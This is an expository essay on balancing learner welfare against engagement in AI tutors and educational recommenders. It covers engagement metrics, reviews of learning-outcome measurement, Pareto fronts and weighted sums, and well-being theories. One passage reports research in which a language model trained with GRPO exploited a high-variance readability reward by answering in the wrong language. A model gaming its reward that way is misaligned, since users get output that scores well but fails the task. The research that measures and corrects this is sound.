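# Weighing Learner Welfare Against Engagement in the Objectives of AI Tutors, Educational Recommenders and Assistants

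## What is being weighed, and how it is measured

Educational recommenders, tutoring systems and AI assistants all influence what a learner studies next and how much help the learner gets. Designers give each system an objective, which is a measurable quantity for the software to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, this quantity is called the reward. It may stand for the learner's good, such as the gain between two tests, or for the platform's, such as how many users return next month. A company that cares about both has to decide how much of one it would give up for the other. It can do so openly, by multiplying each goal by a stated weight and adding the results, or by mapping the best available compromises (a Pareto front). It can also do so without noticing, by measuring only one of the goals.

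Learner welfare means what is good for the learner. It includes skill gain, fair treatment, autonomy and wellbeing, though people disagree about which of these count and how much. Skill gain is the improvement in what someone can do unaided, ideally shown by a later test without the tool. Research tends to focus on skill gain. In *Unveiling the landscape*, Batita and Setyosari reviewed 61 studies of personalised learning on learning management systems, the platforms schools use to distribute course material, and urged researchers to look at outcomes beyond cognitive achievement.

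### Three kinds of system

An educational recommender picks items such as videos, articles or courses from a catalogue. Its designers typically train it to predict how a learner will respond to each item, and it shows the items with the best predictions, so its objective depends on which response they choose. In *Towards an Integrative Educational Recommender for Lifelong Learners*, Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) cut recorded lectures into fragments of about five minutes and built a system, TrueLearn, to predict whether a learner would engage with a fragment, judged by normalised watch time. On data from 18,933 learners, TrueLearn reached an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.677, against 0.640 for a simple rule based on each learner's average past engagement. They justify the objective by calling engagement a prerequisite for learning. This is reasonable,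 since nobody learns from a lecture they never play, but the score measures only how well the system predicts watching. TrueLearn also estimates what each learner knows, but it infers this from watching too.

A tutoring system sets problems, marks answers and gives hints. Many such systems keep a running estimate of the learner's mastery of each skill and update it after every answer, a technique called knowledge tracing. Designers can then make a rise in estimated mastery the objective. *Personalized Education with Ranking Alignment Recommendation* (2025), which concerns the choice of exercises, uses this formula:

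learning effect = (mastery at the end − mastery at the start) / (maximum mastery − mastery at the start)

A learner whose mastery rises from 0.4 to 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, has a learning effect of 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. Dividing by the room left for improvement avoids penalising learners who started high. This objective is much closer to skill gain than watch time is, but it is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly or soon enough. If the mastery figures come from a model of the learner, that model's errors carry over into the learning effect.

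The third kind, the general AI assistant, is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Students use it to study, though its makers did not design it only for that. Developers usually then tune the model towards replies that human raters prefer, often using a second model that predicts the raters' preferences and supplies the reward. Raters see a reply or a conversation, but not whether the student can solve the next problem alone. Developers also build dedicated teaching agents on the same kind of model. A May 2026 scoping review by Shan Li and Juan Zheng, listed by Stanford University's education initiative SCALE, covers 52 studies in which such agents supported students and teachers in science, programming and languages.

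### One learner's week

Santa is a South Korean tutoring app that prepares people for the TOEIC, a test of English listening and reading. *EdNet* (2019) publicly released two years of its logs, from about 780,000 students. Jiwoo is an invented student who uses a similar app.

On Monday she buys a 50-day pass and tries a listening question. The app logs the payment, each time she plays the audio, each answer choice she crosses out and the seconds she takes. On Tuesday she watches a video lecture and pauses it twice. On Wednesday she is tired, but she gets a reminder that her streak, the number of days in a row she has practised, is about to end, so she answers five easy questions and stops. On Thursday she gets a grammar question wrong, reads the explanation and corrects her answer. She skips Friday. On Saturday she completes a lesson by guessing quickly. On Sunday she asks a general AI assistant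 about Thursday's grammar point, and the app has no record of it.

By Sunday evening the platform holds hundreds of timestamped facts about her. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes the most detailed version of the Santa data as including paused videos and crossed-out answers alongside payments, refunds and coupons. Her Wednesday and Thursday sessions each add one to the count of active days, although she probably learned more on Thursday. The platform can't yet record the results she bought the pass for, which will come later, if at all.

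| What the platform might want to know | When it can know |
|---|---|
| Clicks, answers, seconds per question | At once |
| Sessions, streaks, completed lessons | The same day |
| Whether she renews the pass | After some weeks |
| Her TOEIC score | After the exam, if she reports it |
| Whether she still has the skill months later | Only if someone tests her again |
| Her confidence, or a new ambition to work abroad | Only if someone asks |

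Researchers can partly measure learning from logs alone. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (Lyu, Li and Yang, 2026) looked at how often Santa's users answered correctly late in their history, on the first attempt and without help. This is a sensible proxy for unaided skill, but many users have too few answers to calculate it, whereas clicks are recorded for everyone. Of roughly 298,000 users in the scanned logs, only 45,621 had answered at least 50 questions. In a sample of 5,000 of these, just 2,952 had enough late unaided answers for the accuracy figure. The measure was therefore unavailable for about two in five of the sampled active learners, and the logs don't show what the far larger group who left early had learned.

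### What counts as engagement

Engagement metrics count use, such as clicks, minutes, sessions or completed lessons. Retention measures how much users keep coming back, but studies define it differently. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average number of sessions per learner. A product team might instead measure the share of users still active after a month. The two measures can diverge because a few very keen learners can raise the average while most people leave.

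Some researchers combine several measures of activity into one score. *Is Log-Traced Engagement Enough?* (2026) computes an engagement score between 0 and 1 for students reading e-books, based on the number of logged events, time spent, days on which they read, events longer than three seconds, highlights, notes and the share of the material completed. Any such score sets how much a highlight counts relative to a minute of reading, whether or not anyone has justified that weighting.

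Even measures of engagement may not move together. *Personalized Knowledge Transfer Through Generative AI* (2025) compared ordinary lessons with lessons adapted to each learner's career goal. The career-goal group averaged 14.18 sessions against 13.05, and its median session was about 13 per cent longer, but a slightly smaller share of its sessions counted as successful (80.81 per cent against 82.41). The differences in average session length and number of sessions were not statistically significant. A session counted as successful if the platform produced a summary and asked for feedback at the end of a learning unit, so the measure shows only that the learner finished the unit. Jiwoo's Saturday lesson would probably have counted as successful too.

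### Who has a stake

Besides the learner and the platform, other parties have interests to weigh. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hypothetical system that recommends course material to secondary school students. The students want to pass and to learn. Teachers, who supply and select the material, want their students to learn well. Parents want their children educated, and may review the system's recommendations. The school's management must ensure that the content follows the law and the curriculum. The platform wants economic gain, and outside creators of videos and textbooks want income and reputation.

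Burke and colleagues treat every metric as a proxy for some party's goal and ask designers to check it with the people concerned. Their own example shows how easily a measure can fail to capture its goal. The platform's goal is economic gain, but the listed measures are that the system works properly and satisfies the other parties' requirements. They include no revenue or retention figure, although both appear in the parallel example of a music service. One party's goals can also conflict. Passing a course and learning its subject overlap, but a system that drills likely exam questions may serve the first at some cost to the second.

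Measuring learner welfare is even more complicated when teachers receive the recommendations. *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice* suggests judging these systems by how closely they match the lessons teachers expect and by how much work they save. Teachers can reasonably want both, but neither criterion measures what the class learns.

### Why the quick measures win

A recommender that learns from clicks receives feedback within seconds of each suggestion. Judging one by grades takes much longer. Burke and colleagues sketch a procedure that records how readily each student accepts recommendations over a semester, then correlates this with the student's final grade. The designers receive only one grade per student per semester, for what may be hundreds of recommendations, so they cannot tell which ones helped. The correlation may also arise because diligent students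 both follow recommendations and earn good grades. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, removes this second problem, but the designers must still wait for the final grades.

Financial incentives also favor measuring engagement. A company that sells 50-day passes learns within weeks whether a customer renews, and daily use is an earlier sign of whether they will. The company cannot base next week's product decision on an exam result that arrives after the pass has expired, or never arrives.

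Speed matters more because the quick measures may not track quality closely, at least for video. *Recommender Systems in Health Professions Education*, which discusses medical students' reliance on YouTube, cites a study by Camm and colleagues that found no correlation between videos' quality, as rated with a scoring tool, and their hits, likes, dislikes or search ranking.

### How often researchers measured learning

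*Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (Askarbekuly and Luković, 2024) reviewed 28 journal articles, selected from 1,395 potentially relevant papers found in three computer science databases. The most common optimisation target was user rating, which nearly half the articles used. Some systems asked users for ratings, and others inferred them from behaviour such as clicks. Twelve of the 28 articles optimised something centred on learning, such as academic performance or the estimated probability that a learner had mastered a concept.

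Fewer papers assessed whether learners had achieved the intended outcomes. Askarbekuly and Luković put the share at roughly a third, though their text counts ten papers and their summary table nine. Only five of the nine in the table used formal assessment of real students, mostly within courses that already had exams. Two others tested their systems only in simulation, and two reported no evaluation. One of the simulated systems used the number of contacts with other learners as a sign that someone had learned a concept.

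The review offers several explanations. Researchers may have carried their metrics over from entertainment and online shopping, where a click or a purchase is close to the business goal. Public datasets hold mostly ratings and engagement data. Learning is hard to measure, especially outside formal courses, where there is no existing exam to use. Many researchers also seem to assume that relevant items engage learners and that engaged learners learn more. Askarbekuly and Luković accept that earlier research partly supports these assumptions, but they object that a system built on them cannot tell a good activity from a poor one that people enjoy equally, because it credits both with the same learning. They also point to a classroom study in the sample in which higher satisfaction and self-evaluation did not reliably go with better performance.

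Twenty-eight papers is a small base, and the selection left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Rüdian (2026), in *Personalization in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, partly fills that gap with a newer review of two conference series from 2015 to 2025. It found 234 papers that had built some form of personalisation, from recommenders to dashboards and tailored feedback. Only 60 of them, about a quarter, measured effects on learning outcomes. The share was 33 of 90 in Educational Data Mining, the more algorithmic series, and 27 of 144 in Learning Analytics and Knowledge. Rüdian did not count clicks, satisfaction or time on task as learning unless a study had argued for the link, and warned against confusing more activity with more learning. He did count estimated mastery, so fewer than 60 studies may have used a separate unaided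 test. Most studies in both reviews did not measure what learners gained, but the reviews cover different kinds of system and apply different rules, so the difference between a third and a quarter is not evidence of a trend.

A platform that follows the same habits could raise its session counts while its learners gained less skill, and its routine reports would show an improvement. A trade-off that the usual metrics do not show is a hidden conflict. Session counts and skill gain may also rise together in most products, and the quick measures may do little harm. Evidence is needed to determine when the learner's goals and the platform's agree, when they conflict, and whether anyone would notice a conflict.

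## Formal theory: weights, limits and Pareto fronts

Two goals conflict when a designer can improve one only by accepting less of the other. To check for this, the designer needs a score on each goal for every version of the system that the company could run. Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with pursuing several goals at once, offers several methods for choosing between the versions, and these methods can give different answers from the same scores.

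### Which goals compete

*A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) sorts the competing goals of recommenders into five groups. Quality goals call for recommendations that are relevant but also varied and new to the user. Stakeholder goals belong to different parties. On a hotel-booking site, for example, guests want a room that suits them, owners want their hotels to appear, and the site may prefer slightly more expensive hotels because it earns a commission. Time-horizon goals set the short term against the long term. A misleading headline, for instance, brings clicks today but may damage the reader's trust later. User-experience goals include showing enough options without overwhelming people, and engineering goals include keeping a model's running costs low and making it easy to repair.

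The groups overlap, and in education it is easy to mistake long-term goals for the learner's goals. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives customer retention and satisfaction as examples of long-term goals, and click-through rates and profitability as examples of short-term ones. Retention is a platform goal even over a long period. A learner who buys a third exam-preparation pass because she has failed twice improves retention. Skill gain is both a long-term goal and a learner's goal, but the survey, which draws mostly on films, music, news and shopping, has no separate category for it.

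Goals in different groups don't always conflict. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe a nine-week field trial by Panniello and colleagues, in which a company sent customers personalised newsletters. Considering profit when choosing recommendations raised profit without reducing customers' trust. They add that few studies examine trade-offs in real-world experiments and most rely on historical data.

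### Four policies

A policy is a rule that decides what the system does next, such as which exercise it sets or how much help it gives. Suppose a tutoring company has scored four policies from 0 to 1 on both skill gain and engagement. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | What it does | Skill gain | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sets hard problems and gives few hints | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | Mixes hard problems with easy ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
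| C | Sets easy games and rewards streaks | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | An older version of B | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each policy now has a vector (an ordered list) of scores, such as (0.9, 0.2) for A. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. B dominates D because B scores 0.5 on both goals and D scores 0.4. Neither A nor C dominates D, because A has lower engagement than D and C has lower skill gain.

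*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. Here it consists of A, B and C. The company can discard D without deciding how much each goal matters, because anyone who values both goals would prefer B to D. Choosing among the other three requires that decision. Moving from A to B gives up 0.4 of skill gain for 0.3 of engagement, and moving from B to C gives up 0.3 of skill gain for 0.4 of engagement.

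### Weighted sums

The most common way to make that judgement is to turn the two scores into one. Let w be the weight on skill gain, between 0 and 1, and give engagement the rest:

total = w × skill gain + (1 − w) × engagement

The company then picks the policy with the highest total. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits this method to Zadeh in 1963, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear weighting as still by far the most popular way of combining goals in multi-objective decision processes. For the four policies the totals simplify to:

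- A: 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.5
- C: 0.9 − 0.7w
- D: 0.4

| Weight on skill gain (w) | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.4 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | A and C tie |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4 | A |

If both weights are above zero, the winner is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. If skill gain has a weight of zero, this is no longer guaranteed. A policy scoring (0.1, 0.9) would tie with C, although it teaches less and holds attention no better.

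A policy can be on the front without winning at any weight, so the reverse does not hold. B always scores 0.5. It beats A only when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and C only when w is above 4/7 (about 0.57), and no weight satisfies both conditions. A's total rises with w and C's falls, and they meet at 0.55 when w is one half, so the better of the two always scores at least 0.55.

The reason is clearer on a graph with skill gain on the horizontal axis and engagement on the vertical axis. The straight line from A to C has its midpoint at (0.55, 0.55), and B lies on the side nearer the origin. Points with the same weighted total also form a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. As the total increases, this line moves outwards, and the last policy it touches is A or C, whatever its slope. Varying the weights reaches every part of the front only if the front is convex, which here means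 that it bulges outwards. The standard source for this limitation is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to find extreme solutions, which makes them risky when the front's shape is unknown.

If the tutoring company's engineers tried a hundred weights between 0 and 1 and kept the highest-scoring option for each, they would find only A and C, with an abrupt switch between them at a weight of one half. They might report that no compromise exists, even though B was available.

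One reply is that the company could mix A and C. Randomly assigning half its learners to each gives an average of 0.55 on both goals, which beats B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that, once random mixtures are allowed, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to construct the whole front. This result holds for averages, which no individual learner in the mixture receives. Jiwoo, the invented learner preparing for an English test, would have an equal chance of a skill gain of 0.9 or 0.2. A company that cares how gains are spread among its learners could reasonably choose B for everyone.

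### Limits and strict priority

A guardrail is a limit that one measure must respect while the company maximises another. The company might maximise skill gain among policies that score at least 0.5 on engagement. Only B and C meet this limit, and B has the higher skill gain, so the company chooses B. No weight could produce this result. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) states more generally that varying the limit can find solutions on the parts of a front that weighted sums miss, though it takes more computation.

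Weights and limits are alternative ways to state the same problem. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe three ways Zhang and Hurley stated it in 2008 for a recommender that had to be both relevant and varied. The recommender could maximise variety while keeping relevance above a tolerance, maximise relevance while reaching a set level of variety, or maximise a weighted combination of the two.

It matters which goal has the floor, because anything above the floor can be traded away to increase the other goal. With a floor of 0.2 on engagement, maximising skill gain selects A. With a floor of 0.2 on skill gain, maximising engagement selects C. A company using either rule could truthfully say that it protects one goal while pursuing the other, but learners would have very different experiences under the two rules.

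A floor also treats a near miss as a complete failure. A policy scoring (0.9, 0.49) would lose to B under the 0.5 floor, though most people would probably accept a loss of 0.01 in engagement for 0.4 more skill gain. Raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.51 rules out B and leaves only C, so skill gain drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Somebody still has to justify the number, and Jannach and Abdollahpouri say that the main question for a 2010 recommender that Jambor and Wang built with constrained optimisation is how to find the right threshold in practice.

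The weighted Chebyshev method can also select B. It chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is (0.9, 0.9) and the goals have equal weight, A's largest shortfall is 0.7 on engagement, C's is 0.7 on skill gain, and B's is 0.4 on both, so the method selects B. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), changing the weights can find the complete front whatever its shape, though the method sometimes returns dominated options as well.

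Under strict priority, the company ranks the policies on the more important goal and uses the other only to break ties. It chooses C if engagement comes first and A if skill gain does, and in the latter case no amount of extra engagement could change the choice. Exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the less important goal almost never affects the result. The company can give it more influence by treating scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as tied.

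Developers of language models use a softer form of priority. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that counts only once another reward has reached a threshold. In *ORPG* (2026), a secondary goal for answer length has no effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Applied to the four policies, such a rule might count engagement only if skill gain is at least 0.5. C then loses all its credit for engagement, and its total at w = 0.25 falls from 0.725 to 0.05. B still scores 0.5 and A 0.375, so an ordinary weighted sum now selects B, the compromise.

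### What a choice reveals

Many companies never write down a weight, but their decisions can imply one. Suppose the tutoring company considers A and C and launches C. If it was maximising a weighted sum, then

0.9 − 0.7w > 0.2 + 0.7w

and so w must be below one half. The company has shown that it gives skill gain less weight than engagement on these scales. This is an implicit weight. More generally, a company that gives up an amount s of skill gain for an amount e of engagement reveals that w / (1 − w) is no greater than e / s. The ratio works like a price. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives goods that people can buy and sell on an open market as a case that suits linear weights. Skill gain has no such market, so a single fixed price for it needs some other defence.

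If the company launches B when A and C are also available, no weight fits, because choosing B over A requires w below 3/7 and choosing B over C requires w above 4/7. The company must be using some other rule, such as a floor. Inferring a weight from a choice also assumes that the company knew both scores. A team that measures only engagement will choose C, which has the highest engagement score, 0.9. In effect it gives skill gain a weight of zero, but it may never have considered the trade-off, so the launch doesn't show that its members don't care whether people learn.

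### Units, scale and variance

A stated weight can be interpreted only if the designers also state the units. Suppose the company records engagement in minutes per day, with 60 minutes equal to the old score of 1. A now scores 12 minutes, B 30, C 54 and D 24, while skill gain stays between 0 and 1. With equal weights, A's total is 6.45 and C's is 27.1. Only the units have changed, but C now easily beats A, with which it had tied. The weight on skill gain would have to exceed 60/61, or about 98.4 per cent, for A to win. A company that gave skill gain 98 per cent of the weight could therefore still end up running the streak games.

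The usual remedy is to put the goals on a common scale, for instance by setting the lowest score on each goal to 0 and the highest to 1. The result then depends on which policies are in the comparison. After rescaling, A becomes (1, 0) and C becomes (0, 1), so at equal weights they tie at 0.5. Adding a failed prototype with a skill gain of 0.2 and three minutes of daily use breaks the tie. The prototype dominates no other policy and nobody would launch it, but it lowers the bottom of the engagement scale. A's rescaled engagement rises from 0 to about 0.18 and its total rises to 0.59, so it beats C.

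Scale matters again when a designer trains a model on several rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The software adds up each answer's rewards, then calculates the answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with a high advantage more likely. A reward that is nearly the same for every answer barely affects the advantage, however important its goal.

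Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved this for very large groups of answers. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added with equal weight. The total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1, so its correlations with the two rewards are roughly 0.2 and 0.98, and training would mostly follow the second. Each reward's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation, so weights help only to the extent that they offset the difference in spread. With weights of 0.8 on the steadier reward and 0.2 on the more variable one, the products are 0.8 and 1.0, so the more variable reward still has more influence. If a tutor's skill-gain reward varied little between replies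 and its engagement reward varied a lot, a designer could weight skill gain four to one and still train mainly for engagement.

Ichihara and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one printed example it answered in simple English instead of Japanese. In translation into Chinese, the share of its output that was not Chinese rose from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent. When they divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, the share was 5.6 per cent. Variance was only part of the problem, because the model could score well on readability while answering in the wrong language. When they added a penalty for doing so,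 ordinary GRPO brought the share down to 1.2 per cent.

Dividing each reward by its own spread is also a choice of weights. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) notes that this erases the rewards' relative scale, which it preserves by using a single shared scale. Dividing each reward separately would discard the priorities of designers who had set the relative scale deliberately. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every goal an equal coefficient, which can be wrong when some goals matter more, and they leave other weightings to future work.

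Even on a common scale, a change in the weights may not change behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the rate moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear rise. This happened both with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, which rescales each reward separately, so differences in variance cannot fully explain it. They attribute it to a difference in difficulty. Writing short answers is much easier to learn than solving hard problems, so training improves the easier reward first.

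They had more success with a conditional reward, which gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. Under their own training method, accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With the conditional reward, changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect on behaviour. These experiments covered mathematics and translation and did not directly test how learners respond to a tutor. But they show that a published weight is weak evidence of what a system does unless its makers also report the scores on each goal at several weights.

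### What a front can and cannot show

Plotting the front avoids choosing a weight in advance, and it can expose trade-offs that a single measure hides. Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics*, trained five recommenders on data about music, books and films, with 32 settings for each. They scored every setting on accuracy, variety, novelty and popularity bias (the tendency to recommend what is already popular). For each recommender, they kept the settings that no other setting of that recommender dominated.

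On the film data, comparing accuracy with popularity bias, the recommender EASE had 21 settings on its front and RP3β had 15. But EASE's settings were bunched together, with a spread of 0.06 against 0.87 for RP3β, so the designers of a service built on EASE could adjust it repeatedly and get almost the same compromise each time. EASE was among the most accurate of the five recommenders, and a team that looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice this.

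When a front contains several policies with different scores, the measured goals conflict among the available options. For the tutoring company, any policy on its list that beats A on engagement teaches less. This finding is only as reliable as the scores. B dominates D by 0.1 on each goal, so if the measurements could be wrong by that much, the company cannot be sure that D is off the front.

A front also depends on which goals the company measures. Suppose it later surveys its learners about stress and finds that D is the least stressful policy. With stress as a third score, no other policy dominates D, so D returns to the front. The company had discarded a policy that some learners would have preferred, based on a comparison that seemed to require no value judgement.

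The conflict may also come from the available options rather than the goals. If the company invented a policy E scoring (0.8, 0.8), E would dominate B and have the highest weighted sum for every w between 1/7 and 6/7. A and C would remain on the front, but only someone who cared very little about one of the goals would choose them. The original front did not show that E was possible. Paparella and colleagues' fronts likewise cover only the settings they tried. Because they drew a separate front for each recommender, a setting on one front may also be worse in every respect than a setting on another.

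Finally, the front does not determine which of its points to choose. A, B and C are all on it, and more data about the same two goals would only locate them more precisely. Jannach and Abdollahpouri regard finding the right balance as one of the main difficulties in practice. They say that people from different units of the organisation may have to agree on it, but learners do not belong to any of those units.

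## Ethical argument: what is good for a learner, and who may set the weight

To choose a point on the Pareto front, a tutoring company must decide how much skill gain matters compared with engagement, and that depends on what is good for a learner. People disagree about this, so the company must also decide whose view should count.

### Three accounts of a learner's good

Suppose Jiwoo, who is preparing for an English test, happily finishes ten easy vocabulary games in an evening but closes the app when a difficult grammar exercise appears, even though the exercise would teach her more.

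The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful for getting something else. A high test score is useful to Jiwoo if it gets her a job, but that leaves open what makes the job good for her. Philosophers usually divide answers to that question into three families, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work for this division.

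| Account | What is good for Jiwoo | What a tutor would maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experience | Her enjoyment over her whole life |
| Desire theories | Getting what she wants | The satisfaction of her desires, once someone has decided which ones count |
| Objective list theories | Certain things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, whether or not she wants them | Her progress on every item on the list |

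Hedonists count pleasure over a whole life, and a few dull hours of grammar could let Jiwoo enjoy years of conversation in English, so hedonism may not favour the vocabulary games. An app cannot measure those years of enjoyment, so its designers may be tempted to use her enjoyment of each lesson instead. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022) gives some reason for caution, because it found no broad correlation between how much students said they enjoyed various teaching techniques and how well they said each one helped them meet the course's learning objectives.

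Desire theories face a different problem, because Jiwoo wants both to skip the exercise and to pass the test. Designers will give her games if they go by her clicks, but grammar if they go by her reason for buying the pass. Some desire theorists count only what a person would want under idealised conditions, a variant that PhilPapers' *Well-Being* includes among the subjective theories. Designers would then have to guess what Jiwoo would choose if, say, she knew how much each lesson would teach her.

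An objective list that includes knowledge gives the most direct support for a high weight on skill gain, but not for maximising skill gain alone, since the list usually includes other goods and may include enjoyment.

All three accounts support teaching Jiwoo grammar if it would make her life more enjoyable, help her get what she most wants and add to her knowledge. If she will never enjoy or want the skill, only an objective list theorist has a reason to teach it to her. A high session count is not good in itself on any of the accounts.

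### Why more use can mean less welfare

Platforms commonly infer what users want from their behavior, relying on an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy.

They model each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, such as a video or a post. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the content:

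- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next.

Each item also costs the user the time she could have spent elsewhere, which the model usually sets at 1. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − 1 from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 may keep the user going for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit but still cost 1 each. The averages are therefore:

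use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this. If welfare would be negative, the user never opens the app and her use is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app starts with v = 3, q = 0.5 and p = 0, and its designers then find a change that raises use from two items to five. At least three things could explain the increase under the formulas.

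| Version | v | q | p | Use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays useful for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Spreads the material thinly | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Is harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

A team that sees only average session length would report the same success in all three cases, but welfare rises in the first and falls in the other two. If the designers keep raising moreishness alone, use peaks at six items when p reaches 0.8. Welfare is then zero, meaning the user is no better off than if she had never opened the app, and any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that welfare is always zero at peak engagement when only moreishness varies.

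They also prove that if the most-used version is not the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best version or have a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Educational software could easily have this flaw without any addictive features.

A feature that makes an item more moreish may also make it more valuable, so moreishness isn't always harmful. If v = 3 + 2p and q stays at 0.5, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lifts use from two items to three and welfare from 4 to 5. Raising p further increases use but lowers welfare. Similarly, a streak counter that gets Jiwoo to practise might help her up to a point.

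Session length alone cannot distinguish these cases, but other data might. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions, checking whether fewer people open the app when sessions are longer, and inserting breaks. If many users leave at a break, system 1 was probably keeping them on the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave the profit motive out of their model to show that good intentions are not enough. They also assume that users do not change, and leave habit formation to future work. This is a serious gap for a tutor, whose purpose is to change what the learner can do. In the model, an item's benefit arrives when the user consumes it, so no skill builds up over weeks and there is no later test.

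The model also lets system 1 prolong a session but not end one. When an item doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides calmly whether to stay. The model can therefore explain why Jiwoo plays a tenth vocabulary game, but not why she impulsively closes the app when the grammar appears. That impulse reduces both her use of the app and her welfare, and a designer who made hard lessons more attractive could improve both.

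### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. A company could be accused of it if it gives skill gain a high weight and so replaces the games Jiwoo picks with grammar. She is an adult and has paid for the app. She may know things the company doesn't, for example that she has had a bad day or no longer needs the test.

However, learners do not always choose materials by what they think will teach them best. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) found that students who had used and liked an AI-supported learning aid often did not choose it when they could pick their own materials for a graded homework problem. The aid required them to answer extra questions, and the researchers suggest that the students weighed its usefulness against the effort. Saving effort can be sensible when homework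 is due, so the students did not necessarily choose badly. But a designer would be wrong to treat their choice as a judgement of the aid's educational value.

One reply to the charge is that the tutor is helping Jiwoo do what she said she wanted. She bought the pass to prepare for the test, so a tutor that insists on grammar is acting like a personal trainer. This is a good answer to the claim that the company is imposing an outside goal on her, but it helps less in setting the weight, because wanting to pass the test does not mean wanting to give up every pleasant evening. Goals also change. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking self is the real one, but Jiwoo's reluctance might be a sign that her plan no longer suits her. The company could defend itself better if it regularly asked her what she wanted.

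A second reply applies only to children. Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues say in *Educational goods and values* (2016) that children are not fundamentally responsible for their choices. Adults already decide much of what children study, partly so that children can later make well-informed decisions of their own. Overriding a ten-year-old's choice of game may therefore serve her future autonomy.

This does not justify maximising her skill gain. Brighouse and colleagues argue that some "childhood goods", such as purposeless play and carefreeness, matter whether or not they help a child develop. Their example is frequent, rigorous testing that improves children's performance and does no lasting harm but makes some of them very anxious. A school might reasonably accept lower performance to spare them that anxiety. The designers of a tutoring app would face the same choice if its most effective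 exercises made children miserable.

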